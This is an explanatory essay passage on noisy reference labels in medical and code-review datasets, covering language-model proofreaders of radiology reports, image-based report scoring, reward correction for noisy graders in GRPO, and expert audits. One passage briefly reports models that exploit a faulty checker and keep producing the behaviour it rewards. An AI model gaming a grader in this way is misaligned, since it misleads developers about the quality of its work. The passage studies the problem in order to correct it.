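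The bigger obstacle is that most archives have one author per record. If 10% of reports mention an effusion, perhaps 10% of patients have one and the radiologists are always right, or perhaps 20% have one and the radiologists miss half. The reports fit both explanations equally well. Even two readers per film aren't enough without further assumptions, because there are five unknowns (the share of patients with an effusion and two error rates for each reader) and the four possible combinations of answers provide only three independent frequencies. With three readers, there are seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies.

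Some hospitals keep both a trainee's draft and a senior radiologist's corrected version, but her judgment isn't independent because she has seen the draft. A developer could instead pay for extra readings of a few hundred films. According to the user's guide for Stan, a statistical programming language, the model extends fairly easily to cases where not every reader judges every item. But the developer can apply the estimates to the rest of the archive only if the archive records who wrote each report, which the public collections don't.

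### Language models as proofreaders

A language model can check a report for contradictions without a second reader. Language models did poorly at flagging telltale phrases in tribunal judgments and unsuitable code review comments. Some errors in radiology reports are easier to recognize, such as a fracture described as on the left in the findings but on the right in the impression.

Most tests use reports in which researchers have inserted errors. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review, describes one such test, in which GPT-4 found 82.7% of the errors, compared with 89.3% for senior radiologists. GPT-4 took 3.5 seconds per report, while the fastest person took 25.1 seconds.

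Detection rates vary widely with the type of error. Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, inserted one error into each of 1,024 reports. GPT-4.1 detected 66.5% of the errors overall. It detected 72% to 85% of inappropriate recommendations, depending on the type of scan, but only 34% to 48% of physically impossible statements, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain. All the test reports contained an error, so a program that flagged every report would have detected 100%.

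Some inserted errors can't be found from the text alone. In one example from *CorBenchX* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2025), "left basal atelectasis" became "right basal atelectasis" in a report that never mentions the collapsed area again. Only the X-ray shows which side is correct. Zou and colleagues tested nine models that can also read images, and the best correctly identified 50.6% of the errors.

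Tests with inserted errors also make false alarms look less important than they are. Precision is the share of flagged reports that really contain an error. If a share e of all reports contain an error, and the proofreader flags a share s of those and a share f of the correct ones, then

precision = es / (es + (1 − e)f).

The table applies this to 10,000 reports and a proofreader that catches 90% of errors.

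| Reports with an error | Correct reports flagged | True errors flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 4.6% | 10% | 414 | 954 | 30% |
| 1% | 10% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 1% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |

The proofreader is equally good in the first three rows, and only the error rate changes. At a 1% error rate, the proofreader raises 11 false alarms for every real error.

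Audits of unaltered reports show the same problem. In *Large-Scale Validation of the Feasibility of GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 caught 84% of the interpretation errors and 89% of the factual errors inserted into head CT reports. It also found 96 errors in 10,000 unaltered reports that physicians had considered correct, but AuntMinnie reports a precision of only 5%.

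Some of the same researchers then tried to reduce the false alarms. In *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared a single prompt with a three-step process on 1,000 real reports. In the three-step process, a small model removes headers and other clutter, a stronger model lists possible errors, and the stronger model rechecks each one against the whole report. This cut the number of flagged reports from 192 to 88 without reducing the number of errors found. Assuming human review costs $3 per report, the total cost per error found fell from about $49 to $19.

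Other teams had better results. Sun, Teichman and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, used two models and flagged a report only if both detected the same type of error. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, checked emergency reports that no senior radiologist had reviewed yet. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3 on the 95,582 reports from Kunming, where two senior radiologists had found a text error rate of 4.6%.

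| Audit | Real reports checked | Flagged reports confirmed to contain an error |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, single prompt | 1,000 | 12 of 192 (6%) |
| Kim and colleagues, three steps | 1,000 | 14 of 88 (16%) |
| Sun and colleagues | 55,339 | 99 of 200 reviewed (50%) |
| Shen and colleagues | 800 | 117 of 207 (57%) |
| Wang and colleagues | 95,582 | 90% |

Differences in error rates explain part of the gap. Kim and colleagues found errors in 1.4% of reports, while at least 15% of the unreviewed emergency reports contained one. The audits also counted different kinds of error. Wang and colleagues included typing mistakes and misnumbered conclusions, which Qwen3 detected almost perfectly, but Qwen3's precision was 75% for contradictions between findings and impression. The models differed too, and newer ones may raise fewer false alarms. So low precision isn't inevitable, but a developer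 can't assume that a proofreader will do as well on another archive.

Experts also disagree about what counts as an error. Sun and colleagues had two radiologists review 200 of the 606 flagged reports. Both confirmed the error in 99 reports, and only one did in another 64. Precision was therefore 50% if both had to confirm an error, but 82% if one was enough.

Only Wang and colleagues had experts read every report, so theirs is the only audit in the table that can show how many text errors the model missed (about 1%). But like any check of the text alone, it couldn't reveal findings missing from the whole report.

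### Checking a report against the image

In *RadRef*, Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) introduced a score that compares a report with the X-ray instead of with another report. Its inputs are the X-ray, the report and the reason for the exam. They designed it for generated reports, but it can also rate the radiologist's original report.

RadRef uses an image model, MedGemma-27B, to estimate the probability that each of 69 possible findings is present. The model answers both whether the finding is there and whether the chest is free of it, and RadRef combines the answers, so a model that tends to say yes to everything ends up near 50%. A second model, RadVLM, describes the X-ray five times without being prompted about any particular finding. If four of the five descriptions mention an effusion, RadRef raises the probability of effusion to at least 80%.

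GPT-4o mini then sorts the findings into those that the report states, denies or doesn't mention, and counts hedged findings as stated. If I is the estimated probability of a finding, the report earns

- I − 0.75 for stating it
- 0.25 − I for denying it
- 0 for not mentioning it.

If the image model gives an effusion a 90% probability, stating it earns 0.15, denying it loses 0.65, and leaving it out earns nothing. At 50%, stating it and denying it both lose 0.25, so leaving it out is better. RadRef gives more weight to findings that matter for the reason for the exam and to those the image model is surer about. It then divides the total by the most that any report could earn for that X-ray, apart from a further reduction for uncertain findings.

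This scoring can detect an omission that a generated report shares with its reference. In the earlier GRPO example, the radiologist overlooked a nodule, and GREEN gave the report that mentioned it a lower score than two reports that didn't. If the image model gives the nodule a 90% probability, RadRef gives extra credit to the report that mentions it, and the radiologist's own report scores lower than it would have with the nodule included. But if the probability is 60%, mentioning the nodule lowers the score by 0.15 before weighting, so RadRef wrongly penalizes the report, as GREEN did.

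Schwartz and colleagues first tested RadRef on ReXVal, a set of 50 X-rays with four candidate reports each. The candidates were real reports about other patients, and six radiologists had counted the errors in them. The table shows how often each score rated the report with fewer errors as better, excluding ties; guessing would give 50%.

| Score | False findings | Omissions | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
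| CRIMSON (a language-model judge) | 77.7% | 68.7% | 76.9% |
| GREEN | 71.4% | 68.5% | 73.9% |
| RadRef | 69.8% | 70.2% | 73.1% |
| RadFact (a language-model judge) | 76.9% | 55.8% | 72.6% |
| RadGraph F1 | 67.2% | 49.7% | 65.3% |
| CheXbert F1 | 56.2% | 63.6% | 59.3% |
| BLEU-4 | 42.2% | 49.1% | 45.1% |

RadRef came close to the best scores without using a reference, and did relatively well on omissions. However, its 73.1% agreement covers only the 61.8% of pairs that it didn't score as ties. If each tie counts as half right, its agreement falls to 64.3%. RadRef does use the image, because its agreement dropped when the researchers matched reports with the wrong X-rays.

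In a second test, two radiologists looked at 100 X-rays and marked omissions and false findings in two reports on each, one written by a radiologist and one by a model. They didn't know which was which. RadRef ranked the two reports in the same order as the radiologists for 63% of the X-rays. For omissions alone, its rank correlation with the radiologists was 0.295, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. That is fairly close to the radiologists' correlation with each other, which was itself only 0.386.

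RadRef did worse at ranking generated reports on different X-rays. For omissions, it agreed with one radiologist 64% of the time and the other 53%. For false findings, it agreed with neither more often than chance. A separate count of stated findings to which the image model assigned a low probability did somewhat better, agreeing with the two radiologists 53% and 62% of the time.

Schwartz and colleagues also checked whether an empty report, with no findings, could outscore one written by the model MAIRA-2. With RadRef, which always gives an empty report zero, the empty report won on 30.7% of 150 X-rays. It won on 10.7% with GREEN, 54.7% with CRIMSON and 90.7% with BERTScore. An empty report can deserve to win if the model's report is mostly wrong, but BERTScore's figure is hard to defend.

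A bigger concern for using RadRef on an archive is that it scored 23.4% of radiologists' reports on 500 X-rays below zero, meaning worse than an empty report. No expert checked whether these reports were that bad. Some probably contain errors, but the share below zero differed by 15.4 percentage points between two image models, so many of the low scores may reflect the image model's mistakes.

The choice of image model also changed how well RadRef agreed with the ReXVal radiologists.

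| Image model | Agreement with radiologists |
|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 73.1% |
| Lingshu-32B | 68.6% |
| RadVLM-7B | 60.0% |
| MedGemma-4B | 43.3% |

With the smallest model, RadRef did worse than guessing. Schwartz and colleagues also measured how accurately the image models recognized findings, but they took the right answers from radiologists' reports, so that check can't reveal blind spots the models share with the reports. An image model might give small effusions a low probability because the reports it learned from rarely mentioned them. RadRef would then miss these omissions, as confident learning does. Schwartz and colleagues call for testing against labels that experts assign from the images alone.

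RadRef doesn't check the side, severity or change over time of a finding, and it can't score anything outside its list. A text proofreader can catch some of those errors, so a developer might reasonably use both.

### Choosing records for an expert audit

Whichever method a developer uses, experts still have to check some of the records. If they check only the flagged ones, they can measure false alarms but not missed errors, so they also need to check a random sample of unflagged records.

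Suppose a method flags 2,000 of 100,000 reports. Experts check 200 of the flagged reports and find 60 wrong (30%), then check 400 unflagged reports and find 12 wrong (3%). The estimated number of wrong reports is

2,000 × 0.30 + 98,000 × 0.03 = 600 + 2,940 = 3,540.

About 3.5% of the archive is wrong, and the method flagged only about a sixth of the errors. The 600 reports checked contained 72 errors, but this 12% rate is far too high for the whole archive because flagged reports were overrepresented in the check. The estimate for unflagged reports is imprecise, since finding 12 errors among 400 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1,500 to 5,100 errors in total.

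The same weighting matters when experts check equal-sized samples from groups of different sizes. Sun and colleagues sampled 50 reports for each of four error types, so they learned something about every type. To estimate precision for all 606 flagged reports, they would have to weight each type by its number of flags.

A random sample measures the overall error rate well but is poor at revealing habits. If 5% of films show a small effusion, as in the earlier example, a random sample of 400 includes only about 20 of them, so even a strong habit of omitting them is easy to miss. Checking 100 films from patients likely to have small effusions, such as those recovering from heart surgery, would make the habit much easier to see.

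To decide which groups to check, a developer can compare how often different departments mention a finding. If one department mentions old fractures in 4% of its reports and another with similar patients never does, the second department's films are worth rechecking. A small sample with no errors doesn't prove that there are none, because even after 100 correct records in a row, the true error rate could still be about 3%.

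In archives with a lot of copied text, the developer should sample patients instead of notes. Otherwise, one copied mistake could count as several separate errors.

In radiology, the experts should read the image before they see the report, and they shouldn't know whether the method flagged that report. Some should come from outside the department, since local radiologists may share its habits. At least two experts should judge each report, because the radiologists in Sun and colleagues' audit disagreed about almost a third of the reports they reviewed.

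## Correcting, reweighting or replacing references

An audit can roughly identify what is wrong with an archive, but it doesn't fix the references. The cheapest fix is to have a language model rewrite them, but rewriting can't recover a nodule that the radiologist never saw. A second radiologist can find it by rereading the film, though this costs much more. The best remedy depends on which flaw is causing the harm.

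### Rewriting code review comments

Rewriting removed much of the local style from radiology reports and many unsupported facts from discharge summaries. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* describes a similar attempt to improve the CodeReviewer comments, which produced a dataset called CuREV. Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model, scored the relevance of all 176,613 comments from 1 to 10. The researchers dropped the 5,895 that scored below 4, such as "This is gross", and had the same model rewrite the rest to be clearer, shorter and more polite without changing the message.

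They then fine-tuned two copies of a smaller model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, one on original comments and the other on CuREV's versions of the same comments. The comments generated by the copy trained on the originals had a BLEU score of 7.71, while those from the other copy scored 11.26, 46% higher. In another test, they asked the smaller model to revise a code change based on a comment. CodeBLEU, which measures how closely a revision matches the programmer's own, was 0.36 with the original comments and 0.44 with CuREV's, 22% higher. The researchers only prompted the model in this test, although the paper's introduction credits this gain to fine-tuning too.

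*Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness*, a 2026 follow-up from the same group, presents a version called CuREV+, which keeps the 92,894 comments that Llama had rated civil, clear and concise. Llama rewrote only the other 77,824, using ten randomly chosen good comments as examples for each rewrite.

| Comments used | BLEU of generated comments | CodeBLEU of revised code | Revisions identical to the programmer's, out of 20,000 | Comments that begin with "Consider" |
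|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.71 | 0.36 | 408 | not reported |
| CuREV | 11.26 | 0.44 | 445 | 74% |
| CuREV+ | 11.05 | 0.49 | 463 | 6% |

The BLEU gains are weak evidence of better comments because the researchers tested each model on its own version of the references. A model trained on CuREV can match the first word of most test comments by starting with "Consider", and the 2026 paper acknowledges that this may inflate the score. The word can't explain the whole gain, since CuREV+ mostly avoids it and keeps nearly all of the improvement. But Llama still wrote almost half of the comments in CuREV+, and one model's sentences are probably easier to predict than those of thousands of programmers.

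A fairer test would compare all three models on the same human comments. Liu and colleagues did this when they filtered the CodeReviewer data, and found a gain of 13%.

The CodeBLEU results are more convincing, because the target was always the programmer's own revision. However, Llama saw the code when it rewrote each comment, and it has about ten times as many parameters as the model that made the revisions. Llama may have worked out part of the solution and put that in the comment. The researchers could test this by having Llama write comments without seeing the reviewer's, then checking whether those help just as much.

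Some rewritten comments contain advice that the original reviewer didn't give. One reviewer asked, with some swearing, whether the code should return −1 or 0 for an invalid ID. In CuREV, the question became a recommendation to return 0, and in CuREV+ it became a suggestion to use a more explicit value or an exception.

The share of comments that Llama classified as recommending a specific action rose from 62.6% in the original comments to 90.2% in CuREV and 92.2% in CuREV+. The actual increase may be smaller. The percentages add up to 100% for the original comments but 118% for CuREV, so the researchers may have counted comments with several labels differently in the two sets.

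A model can learn this confident manner. In one test case, a programmer had added an import, a line that makes code from elsewhere available. CuREV's reference comment was a question about why the import was needed. The model trained on CuREV instead recommended removing the import because the code didn't use it. The paper describes this recommendation as accurate, but it prints only import lines, so a reader can't check whether the rest of the code used the import.

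Llama also graded its own rewrites. It gave CuREV's comments an average of 8.96 out of 10 for clarity, up from 7.71, and 8.05 for conciseness, up from 6.89. The two starting averages seem to be swapped in both papers, judging by their figures for each category, which would overstate the gain in clarity. Neither paper reports checking whether the rewritten comments were right about the code.

### Correcting the reward

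Developers can also leave the references alone and adjust the scores. Recall the grader that rejects right answers with probability a and accepts wrong ones with probability b. If the developer knows both rates, the adjustment is

corrected reward = (observed reward − b) / (1 − a − b).

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, an observed reward of 1 becomes 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and a reward of 0 becomes −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14. The average corrected rewards are then

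- right answer: (0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.1) / 0.7 = 1
- wrong answer: (0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1) / 0.7 = 0.

The grader still makes mistakes on individual answers, but they cancel out on average.

In ordinary GRPO, this correction has no effect. If one of four answers gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, its advantage is +1.73 and theirs are −0.58. The correction changes the rewards to 1.29 and −0.14, but the advantages stay the same. Subtracting b from every reward lowers the group's mean by the same amount, and dividing by 0.7 scales the standard deviation by the same factor as the rewards.

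El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, point out this problem and offer two solutions. One is Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They tested it on mathematics problems with the same error rates as above. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model and test | Perfect grader | Flawed grader | Flawed grader, corrected |
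|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.33 | 69.40 | 71.17 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.69 | 59.84 | 71.04 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.93 | 39.70 | 43.32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.76 | 51.01 | 51.70 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.24 | 39.49 | 45.16 |

The correction helped every model, but perhaps by strengthening the training updates rather than by removing the grader's errors. With fixed error rates, its only effect in Dr. GRPO is to multiply every advantage by 1/0.7, or about 1.43. A developer could get much the same effect without knowing a or b, by raising the learning rate and weakening the penalty for drifting from the starting model. This scaling might explain why Llama-3.2-1B did better with a corrected flawed grader than with a perfect one. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest instead that the correction may help the model generalize by acting as a form of regularization.

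The other solution keeps GRPO's division by the standard deviation, but uses an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without grading mistakes. If half of the answers in a group are right, the true rewards have a variance of 0.25. The corrected rewards have a variance of about 0.505, because the grader's mistakes add 0.255. The method subtracts this added variance and divides by the square root of the rest. Unlike the fixed factor of 1.43, this adjustment varies by question.

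With two real reward models as graders, the full method raised Qwen3-0.6B's score on GSM8K by 2.7 and 2.8 points. But El Mansouri and colleagues also tried the correction without the new standard deviation, which by their reasoning should change nothing. With one of the graders, the score fell from 76.47 to 72.82. They take this as evidence that both parts of the method are necessary. Chance differences between training runs are a likelier explanation, since the advantages should have been the same, and the 3.7-point drop is larger than either gain.

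Reward correction can't stop a model from learning a habitual error in the references. In the earlier example, radiologists leave small effusions out of 70% of the reports on films that show them, but only 3.5% of all references are wrong. If a developer sets both a and b to 0.035, leaving out a small effusion still earns (0.7 − 0.035)/0.93, or 0.72 on average, while stating it earns 0.28. The formula keeps rewards in the same order, so a single pair of rates never changes which behavior earns more.

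Separate rates for these films would work in principle. With a and b both at 0.7, stating the effusion gets a score of (0.3 − 0.7)/(−0.4) = 1 and leaving it out gets 0. But to apply those rates, the developer has to know which films show a small effusion, and could then correct the references instead. So it isn't surprising that such corrections failed on the predictable wrong answers in Zhu and Kang's tests.

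Correction is more promising when the checker itself makes the mistakes, for example by rejecting a right answer in an unusual format. Gupta and Joshi's method sends about 10% of rejected answers to a small model to estimate how many were right. When the rejections depended on format, the method raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2, though the gains with real checkers were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Another system, TinyV, rechecks every answer the checker rejects. It added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step only 6% slower. A radiology developer could similarly use an image model to look for a nodule before penalizing a report that mentions one that isn't in the reference.

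### Paying experts to replace references

Gupta and Joshi found that checking wrong references again was the only remedy that worked. In adjudication, several experts judge a case and settle their disagreements. Zhu and Kang used a similar process to correct their database questions, and the corrections made the trained models more accurate. A third researcher stepped in when the first two disagreed about a correction. They disagreed only twice, perhaps because the second researcher judged a proposed answer instead of writing one independently.

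The time and cost of checking references depend on the task. In the *SWE-Bench Pro V2* audit, engineers spent an average of about 33 minutes on each programming task. Kim and colleagues assumed that checking the text of a radiology report would cost $3. At that price, checking the report for every study in MIMIC-CXR twice would cost about $1.4 million, and rereading the X-rays would probably cost more.

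A developer doesn't have to replace every wrong reference to change what the model learns. In a hypothetical archive of 100,000 films, 5,000 show a small effusion, which the radiologists' reports omit 70% of the time. If experts reread 1,430 of those 5,000 films and add the missing effusions to the reports, the omission rate falls just below 50%, and a reward for agreeing with the reports starts to favor mentioning the effusion. If they reread 1,430 films chosen at random from the whole archive, only about 72 will show a small effusion, and the omission rate will fall only to 69%.

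Reweighting can help when the budget covers only some of the corrections. Suppose the experts correct only 500 of the 5,000 films. The other 4,500 consist of 3,150 omissions and 1,350 mentions. If the developer counts each corrected film four times, the mentions total 3,350 and outweigh the omissions. However, the model may memorize the corrected films instead of learning to recognize small effusions.

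Reducing the weight of doubtful references can also be better than deleting them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that used a model's most common answers as references. Weighting the model's votes with an automatic checker beat simple majority voting in all 15 comparisons, even though the checker's precision was only 25 to 39%. Using the same checker to discard answers made training worse. Many of the proofreading programs for radiology reports are about as imprecise, so their flags may also be more useful for weighting references than for deleting them.

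A small set of sound references may not be enough if the rest of the archive still rewards a bad habit. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty checkers with a perfect one. According to Gupta and Joshi, the perfect checker had to grade every second step to prevent collapse, and even then the model kept producing the behavior that the faulty checker rewarded.

### Training on what happened to the patient

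Experts who reread films may miss the same things the original radiologists missed. Developers can avoid this by training on an outcome instead, such as whether the patient was in pain. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* discusses a 2021 study by Pierson and colleagues that did this with knee X-rays.

Radiologists grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which dates from the 1950s and comes from work on white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain could come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage in the knee that the grade doesn't measure.

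Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict patients' own pain scores from their X-rays, using 25,049 observations from 2,877 patients, and tested it on another 1,295. Black patients' scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it to 6.1. The table shows how much of each gap the two measures accounted for.

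| Gap in pain between | Radiologists' grade | Network's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 9% | 43% |
| Lower- and higher-income patients | 16% | 32% |
| Patients without and with a college degree | 8% | 30% |

The X-rays evidently contained information about pain that the radiologists' grades did not capture. If the researchers had used those grades as the reference standard, a network that detected this information would have scored lower because its output differed from the grades.

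The mix of patients in the training data also mattered. The network accounted for 4.7 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. A version trained without Black patients accounted for only 2.3 times as much, while versions trained on diverse samples of the same size averaged 4.9 times.

The study still relied partly on radiologists' opinions, because the network also learned to predict their grades and 18 other features they had recorded. The network's score explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and the researchers couldn't tell which features of the knee the network was using. They estimated that replacing the grade with the network's score could raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery from 11% to 22%. Whether those patients would benefit from surgery is unknown.

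Outcomes have their own biases. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* cites research in which using health costs as the measure could disadvantage Black patients. Costs depend on how much care people get as well as how ill they are, so a sick patient who gets little care can look healthy. Treatment can also mislead a model. If doctors find a collapsed lung early and the patient recovers, a model trained on recovery might learn that the collapse was harmless.

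A model can also predict an outcome from the wrong part of the image. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a paper on detecting such shortcuts, cites one case in which the scanner's identity predicted hip fracture labels perfectly, and others in which models used chest drains as a sign of pneumothorax. Doctors insert those drains to treat the condition, so such a model could miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. Pierson and colleagues checked for this problem and found no sign that their network relied on image artifacts or features specific to one recruitment site.

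Outcomes are harder to use for written reports, because a pain score doesn't specify what a report should include. They could still settle some disputes. For example, a later CT scan can show whether a "possible" nodule was there. In law, a successful appeal can expose a wrong ruling, but many people who lose don't appeal. A crash can show that a code reviewer missed a bug, but only if the faulty code runs.

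### Several references and expert criteria

Developers can also collect several references for each case, but the benefit depends on how they combine them. Suppose three radiologists independently report on the same film, which shows a small effusion, and each has a 70% chance of leaving it out. The table gives the average reward for agreeing with the references.

| References used | Stating the effusion | Leaving it out |
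|---|---|---|
| One report | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Majority of three reports | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Agreement with any of the three | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| Every finding that any of the three mentions | 0.66 | 0.34 |

If three radiologists each usually leave an effusion out of their reports, a majority vote makes the omission more common. Accepting a model's answer when it matches any of the three reports doesn't help either, because at least one report usually omits the effusion, and a model that omits it too would be marked correct. Of these methods, only pooling, which counts a finding as present if any radiologist reports it, favors the true statement. However, it also pools false alarms. If each radiologist independently reports an effusion on 5% of clear films, the pooled reference will be wrong on about 14% of them. Pooling also works less well if the radiologists tend to omit the effusion on the same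 films.

Accepting agreement with any one of several references makes more sense for code review, because two reviewers can make different, sound criticisms. The benefit may be modest where there is usually one right answer. Gupta and Joshi mention a method for training models to reason in which adding equivalent answers to the reference helped only slightly.

Expert-written criteria don't depend on any one report. A radiologist could require every report on a patient recovering from heart surgery to state whether there is any fluid around the lungs, even a small amount. That one criterion would cover thousands of films and target the habit of leaving out small effusions. A grader would still need the film, or a reliable reading of it, to know whether the statement is true.

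Language models seem to write better criteria when they have a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi report that a model scored 35.9 on HealthBench when the checklists used in training came from reference answers, and 32.0 when they didn't. Even an imperfect reference may therefore be better than none for writing criteria.

A good grader can't make up for poor criteria, however. In the study that trained models with medical checklists, even when a strong judge applied the checklist, other judges that compared answers without it preferred the original, untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Experts who write criteria should therefore also compare some of the finished answers without using the criteria.

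### Matching remedies to flaws

| Flaw in the references | Remedy to try first | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Local style or unclear wording | Rewrite the references | The rewriting model adds its own style or changes the meaning |
| Hedges that may be defensive | Compare them with later scans or outcomes | Doctors don't order later scans for every patient |
| Scattered factual errors | Check flagged records, or reduce their weight | The program that flags them misses errors or raises false alarms |
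| Habitual omissions | Have outside experts reread the films most likely to be affected | The experts share the habit |
| Blind spots common to the profession | Train on outcomes | Unequal care, treatment or shortcuts distort the outcome |
| Facts from outside the input | Supply the missing context, or remove those facts | The context is unavailable, or the edited reference loses useful information |
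| Hindsight in court decisions | Use documents written before the ruling | The documents are hard to get and may give only one side |
| Only one of several valid answers | Collect more references, or use expert criteria | The new references or criteria also leave out valid answers |
| Random mistakes by the checker | Correct the reward, or get a second opinion on rejected answers | The estimated error rates are wrong, or the mistakes aren't random |
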